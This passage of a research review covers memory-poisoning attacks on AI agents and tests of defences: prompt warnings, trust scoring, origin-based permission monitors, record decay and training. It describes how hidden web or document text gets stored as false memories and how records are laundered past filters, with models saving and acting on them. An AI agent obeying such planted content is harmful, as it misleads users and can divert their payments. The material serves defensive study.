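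Other coverage from the second half of 2026 mostly concerns further tests, which supports Kasabji. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an attack that the security company Forcepoint demonstrated in August on a test travel assistant. The assistant stored hidden text from a web page and later recommended a fake booking provider. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Forcepoint's researcher Faizan, calls memory poisoning an "emerging attack class". Homeland Security Newswire's September article, *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, draws on 2,614 simulated attacks, some of which looked like normal behavior until their effects appeared in later interactions.

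Because of the same delay, the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are few. A user who receives a biased recommendation weeks after clicking a link may not notice anything wrong with it, and is unlikely to connect it to the link.

Commercial interests also complicate the evidence. Cisco, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Socket all sell security products, and Unit 42's article recommends several of its parent company's products. These companies benefit if customers see the threat as serious, while the companies that sell the assistants benefit if it seems minor or easy to prevent. The basic findings are still fairly secure, because OpenAI and Anthropic changed their software in response and Amazon didn't dispute that the attack worked on an unprotected agent. Claims about how common or damaging the attacks are lack such supporting evidence. The companies that run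 the assistants could best supply that evidence, since their systems handle the incoming links, the saved records and the later answers.

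## Tests of remedies and what they show about the cause

If a change to an agent stops an attack, the attack depended on something the change removed. For example, if an agent stopped acting on a false record once the record included its source, the missing source would be a good explanation for why that attack had worked.

A remedy's success is evidence about the cause only if the remedy changes how the model treats a record it reads. A defence that keeps false records out of the store or the search results can stop an attack, but the model might still trust any record that gets through as much as before.

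| Remedy | What it changes | If a false record still reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and markers around documents | What the agent stores | The model decides as before |
| Filtering by trust score | What the agent stores and retrieves | The model decides as before |
| Fading suspicious records | What the agent retrieves | The model decides as before |
| Permission tied to a record's origin | Which actions the software carries out | The model decides as before, but the software may block the action |
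| Training | How the model decides | The model may decide differently |

### Warnings and markers at the write step

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences against their document attack, all of which add text to the model's prompt. One is a plain warning, at the end of the system prompt, to treat instructions in documents as untrusted data and not to update memory from outside content unless the user confirms it. Another is an optimised warning that replaces the plain one. Its wording came from an automated search in which a language model read transcripts of failed defences and revised the warning.

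The third defence labels the start and end of the outside document and adds a reminder, just before the user's question, that everything between the labels is untrusted. The fourth combines these labels with the plain warning.

The table shows the share of behavior memories each model stored. The first figure in each pair is for the original payload, and the second is for a payload the researchers adapted to the defended prompts.

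| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Markers | Plain warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
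| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The plain warning stopped the attack completely on Gemini but barely affected GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of the false memories. The optimised warning cut that to 1.2%. But the researchers had tuned this warning against the original payload, and its text describes the usual form of such an attack. Against the adapted payload, the share of false memories stored rose from 1.2% to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi.

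The optimised warning also gives a clue to why the plain one failed. It tells the model that the user's own words come after the document, and that attackers phrase their instructions as if the user had typed them. A model that attributed those instructions to the user could save the false memory even while applying the plain warning, which allows anything the user confirms. Gemini made a similar mistake about who was speaking when Rehberger's document caused it to treat an ordinary reply as consent.

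Markers correct this mistake by showing where the document ends. On GPT-5.5 they reduced storage to 4.6%. Their reminder gives almost the same rule as the plain warning but comes later in the prompt, right before the user's question, so its position may have helped as much as the labels did. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test the reminder without the labels.

Models seem to differ in which cues they use. With markers in place, Kimi and GPT-5.5 both identified the document as untrusted in their written reasoning, and Kimi noted that the user hadn't confirmed the claim. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek stored most of the memories despite the markers, but almost none with the optimised warning. Each model ran in a reconstruction of its own product's format, so the differences may come partly from how that format presents documents. The study doesn't report testing the optimised warning and markers together,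 even though the two fail on different models.

For each model, at least one defence reduced how often it stored the original attack, to 3.4% for Kimi and below 1.5% for the others. So these models don't obey every instruction to save something. But general compliance could still explain the result, because a warning is also text in the context, and a model may just follow the clearer of two conflicting instructions.

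The warnings didn't stop the models from saving what users asked them to. In 840 trials with direct requests and either the plain or the optimised warning, the models called the memory tool 99.9% of the time, and the saved text matched the request 95.1% of the time. These trials contained no documents, so they don't show whether a warned model would save something legitimate from a file, such as travel dates, when the user asks it to.

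Pulipaka and colleagues also had a separate model scan documents and mark hidden instructions for removal before the assistant read them. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and none of the clean ones, and it located the hidden text well enough to cut it out in over 95% of cases. The tests used 20 fixed templates rather than payloads adapted to the scanner, so these rates probably overstate its reliability.

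All these defence figures measure storage. Gemini stored nothing when given the plain warning, but in the earlier tests without a warning, it used 83% of the false behavior memories on related tasks.

### Scoring records for trust

Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1 instead of warning the model. A guard, which runs on the same model as the agent, checks whether the agent's code is safe and relevant and whether its answer is correct. Other checks look for known attack patterns, such as an instruction to use one patient's data in place of another's. The system stores only records with a high enough score. Each score falls as its record ages, and the agent ignores records whose scores drop too low.

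The researchers sent 101 attack queries to a hospital agent, in one run for each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the filter. None scored above 0.4, and the filter rejected them all, including the harmless ones. This kept poisoned records out of the store, but the agent could learn nothing from its work. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter stored 82 of 151 candidates. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, but 54 of them were poisoned.

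Sunil and colleagues conclude that filters that store or reject records by score need carefully calibrated thresholds. But no threshold would have fixed the Gemini run. The rejected records scored at most 0.4 and the stored ones exactly 1.0, so any threshold between those values gives the same result. Reducing scores with age doesn't help either, because the scores of false and true records of the same age fall equally fast.

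*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) measured the trade-off over a full range of thresholds. Three models rated records from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the system blocked those that reached the threshold. The test had 27 legitimate tasks and 81 attacks whose records hid their origin.

| Blocking threshold | 0 (blocks everything) | 5 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
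| Legitimate actions allowed | 0% | 33.3% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0% | 3.7% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. A user could really have changed their bank details, and a hospital could really have moved a patient's data, so often you can't tell from a record's text whether the record is true.

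In the Gemini run, the guard gave the false records perfect scores before they entered the store, so trust in memory can't have caused the mistake. The false-premise explanation fits better, since the guard seems to have accepted the claims as plausible. So telling a model to recheck its records may achieve little if it can judge them only by their wording.

### Permission that depends on origin

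Louck therefore proposes to ignore a record's wording and decide what it can be used for based on where it came from. A monitor, which is software outside the model, tracks whether each item came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. Items from users and trusted tools can support consequential actions, such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. The agent's own notes can inform its work, while outside content can't authorise any action.

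An attacker can try to hide a record's origin, which Louck calls laundering. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, a trusted tool may return text that the attacker wrote, or several planted records may seem to confirm one another. Let D(x) be the level of trust that a defence gives a record x, with outside content lowest, the agent's notes in the middle and trusted sources highest. If τ stands for any series of laundering steps, a defence is "malleable" when, for some record,

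D(τ(x)) > D(x)

that is, when laundering can raise a record's level without approval from the user or a trusted source. A filter that judges wording is malleable, because a summary can make a suspicious text look harmless. In Louck's system, a record based on outside content keeps the lowest level however often the agent rewrites it.

The monitor makes its decision just before the agent acts:

1. It finds the value that matters for security, such as the recipient of a payment.
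2. It checks whether any retrieved record from an outside source supports that value. If none does, the action goes ahead.
3. If one does, at least two independent trusted sources must confirm the value, or the user must approve that exact action. The approval works only once.
4. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action.

Suppose an agent has saved the false preference from the invoice email described earlier. The record now looks like an ordinary fact about the user, but the monitor still lists the email as the record's origin. When the agent tries to forward an invoice, it needs the user's approval because no trusted source confirms the address.

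The system guarantees that outside content can't cause a consequential action without one of these approvals. A checking program examined all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three records and at most two sessions, and found no violation. It also confirmed that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. A written argument extends the guarantee to any number of records and sessions, but no program has checked that argument.

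The guarantee assumes that the monitor labels every item correctly and that the attacker cannot forge those labels or fake the user's approval. It also assumes that the confirming sources are independent. When Louck let the attacker control two independent sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring a third source stopped these attacks, but it also means that more legitimate actions need the user's approval.

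Louck tested the system on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones succeeded. Content scoring stopped the direct attacks but none of the laundered ones that had succeeded without it. A defence that traces each record back to the records it came from still let 47% of the laundered attacks through. With the monitor, none of the 192 direct or 192 laundered attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. In a separate test with Mem0, the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero in 96 trials.

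If the monitor's labels are right, the zeros follow almost directly from its rule. The results for the other defences are less certain, because Louck wrote the scenarios and built the versions of those defences used in the comparison.

The guarantee doesn't cover many of the attacks described earlier. The monitor doesn't check ordinary answers, so a false record can still bias a recommendation or a medical explanation. It would also label Microsoft's prefilled requests as coming from the user. It can be hard to tell which record a value came from, particularly if the model assembles an address from fragments in several places.

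The monitor would not flag the notes in *The Memory Trap* either. In the $1.2 million payment task, the agent's note came from a real session with the user and affected only whether the agent asked before paying. The payment account was in a configuration file, so the monitor might stop the payment if it classed that file as outside content.

The monitor's success also doesn't show why a model acts on false records. An agent may attempt the same payment with or without the monitor, so this success is equally consistent with all four explanations.

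### Repairing a store after an attack

Other defences assume that false records are already in the store. DREAM, a method by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, reduces the influence of suspicious records without deleting them. Each record has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the search ranks records by

score = w × sim(q, r)

where sim is the similarity between the request q and the record r. Between tasks, the system adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and measures how far the record moves, compared with its distance from the centre of the store. It treats a record as suspicious if it scores well below average on this test. The score is a sum of three terms, but the third is calculated entirely from the first, so it adds no new measurement.

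A suspicious record loses weight in each round according to

w′ = w × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀(1 + k·s)(1 − c).

Here s is the level of suspicion, which builds up over several rounds, and c measures how useful and reliable the record has been in earlier tasks. The constants λ₀ and k set how fast the record's weight decays. With invented values of λ₀ = 0.1 and k = 4, a fully suspicious record that has never been useful has λ = 0.5. After five rounds its weight has dropped from 1 to 0.08, so the search will rarely select it.

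Under the same formula, a false record could survive. If the agent has followed the record several times without an obvious failure, c may be high. At c = 0.9, λ is only 0.05, and the record's weight is still 0.78 after five rounds. Taken literally, the update rule also lets a true but rarely needed record fade, such as a note about an allergy, because it restores only records that are both stable and useful enough.

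Liu and colleagues report that DREAM cut the success of AgentPoison's backdoor attack on a hospital agent by over 95%, while the agent's accuracy on normal requests rose by up to 25%. In their summary of results, they also claim significant robustness against injection attacks such as MINJA but give no figure. DREAM ran up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for records disagreeing with the consensus, and used 37.7% fewer tokens.

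DREAM may still work less well against MINJA than against AgentPoison. AgentPoison's optimised trigger gives its records unusual embeddings, which an embedding-based test can detect, while MINJA's records resemble normal questions. DREAM also assumes that only a small part of the store is malicious, but in MINJA's original hospital experiments the attacker's records outnumbered the legitimate ones. A false preference in plain language, like those of Pulipaka and colleagues, may have an ordinary embedding.

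DREAM does not check whether a claim is true or who made it. If attacks fail because the search stops returning the false record, the model is still just as likely to trust that record when it does receive it.

### Training a model to doubt what it reads

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the MemPoison attack) changed the model itself. They gave models a task with a useful or misleading workflow (a list of steps for solving it). Misleading workflows lowered the scores of three recent models on all four kinds of task, by 2 to 43 percentage points. The workflows weren't memories, so models can follow bad advice without any special trust in memory.

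The researchers also tested workflows that started well and then either stopped or became misleading. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the models did worse when bad steps followed the good ones than when the workflow ended after the good steps. This suggests that early good advice may make a model slower to notice a later mistake. A false record stored among accurate ones could be harder to notice for the same reason.

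They then trained two smaller models in two stages. The first stage was supervised training, in which each model saw a problem with a misleading workflow and learned to produce a correct solution anyway. The second was reinforcement learning, in which each model tried such problems itself and earned a reward for succeeding, whatever method it used. Neither stage included good workflows.

| Model and task | Stage | No workflow | Good workflow | Misleading workflow |
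|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| | After supervised training | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| | After both stages | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, online shopping | Before training | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| | After supervised training | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| | After both stages | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

Supervised training removed most of the harm from misleading workflows, but the mathematics model then did slightly worse with a good workflow than with none. Wang and colleagues explain that when every workflow in the examples is bad, a model can do as well by ignoring them all as by checking each one. Reinforcement learning restored the benefit of good workflows in mathematics but lost some of the protection against misleading ones. The mathematics scores come from a 30-problem contest, so a ten-point change is three problems.

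The researchers also gave the trained models stored information, some of it corrupted, without training them for this. They report that the models still benefited from reliable records and checked corrupted ones more often than before. Of the remedies here, this training comes closest to teaching a model to recheck its memory. Training on workflows also changed how the models used memory, which suggests that they handle both in a similar way. This fits general compliance as the cause better than a separate trust in memory.

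This training depends on tasks whose results software can check. A model can solve a mathematics problem itself and discover that a stored answer is wrong, but it can't work out whether a user really wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. For such cases, the training would have to reward the model for asking the user.

The training also covered problem-solving mistakes, not acts that a model should refuse. A model could learn to check every stored calculation and still follow a note that its user doesn't want to confirm payments. Fable 5 rarely followed such notes in *The Memory Trap*, which shows that a model can be more careful, but not which part of its training made it so.

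### Testing remedies at the decision to act

Most of these remedies control what enters the store or what the search returns. The source labels in AuthMem-Bench are an exception, because the model reads them when it decides whether to act.

The defence experiments of Pulipaka and colleagues could be repeated at this later stage, with the markers around retrieved records instead of documents, to measure how often the model acts on false records. Each false sentence should also be tested in a marked document, with the same stated source and position. If the markers worked well on the document but poorly on the memory, that would be evidence that the model places special trust in memory. If they worked equally well on both, the model was probably making the same mistake about the source in each case.

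Studies of filtering and repair could report the use rate for surviving false records, meaning how often the model acts on them. A record that passes a strict filter may be unusually convincing, so the model might act on it more often than on an average false record. A defence could then lower the overall success rate of attacks while the use rate rises.

An experimenter could test whether a remedy protects a model's trained values by taking requests that the model refuses when a user makes them directly, and running each one with no record, with an unmarked record, and with a record marked with its source. If the model complied when the record was unmarked but refused when it was marked, the refusal would depend on who appeared to be asking. If the model complied in both cases, marking the source would not be enough to protect the refusal.
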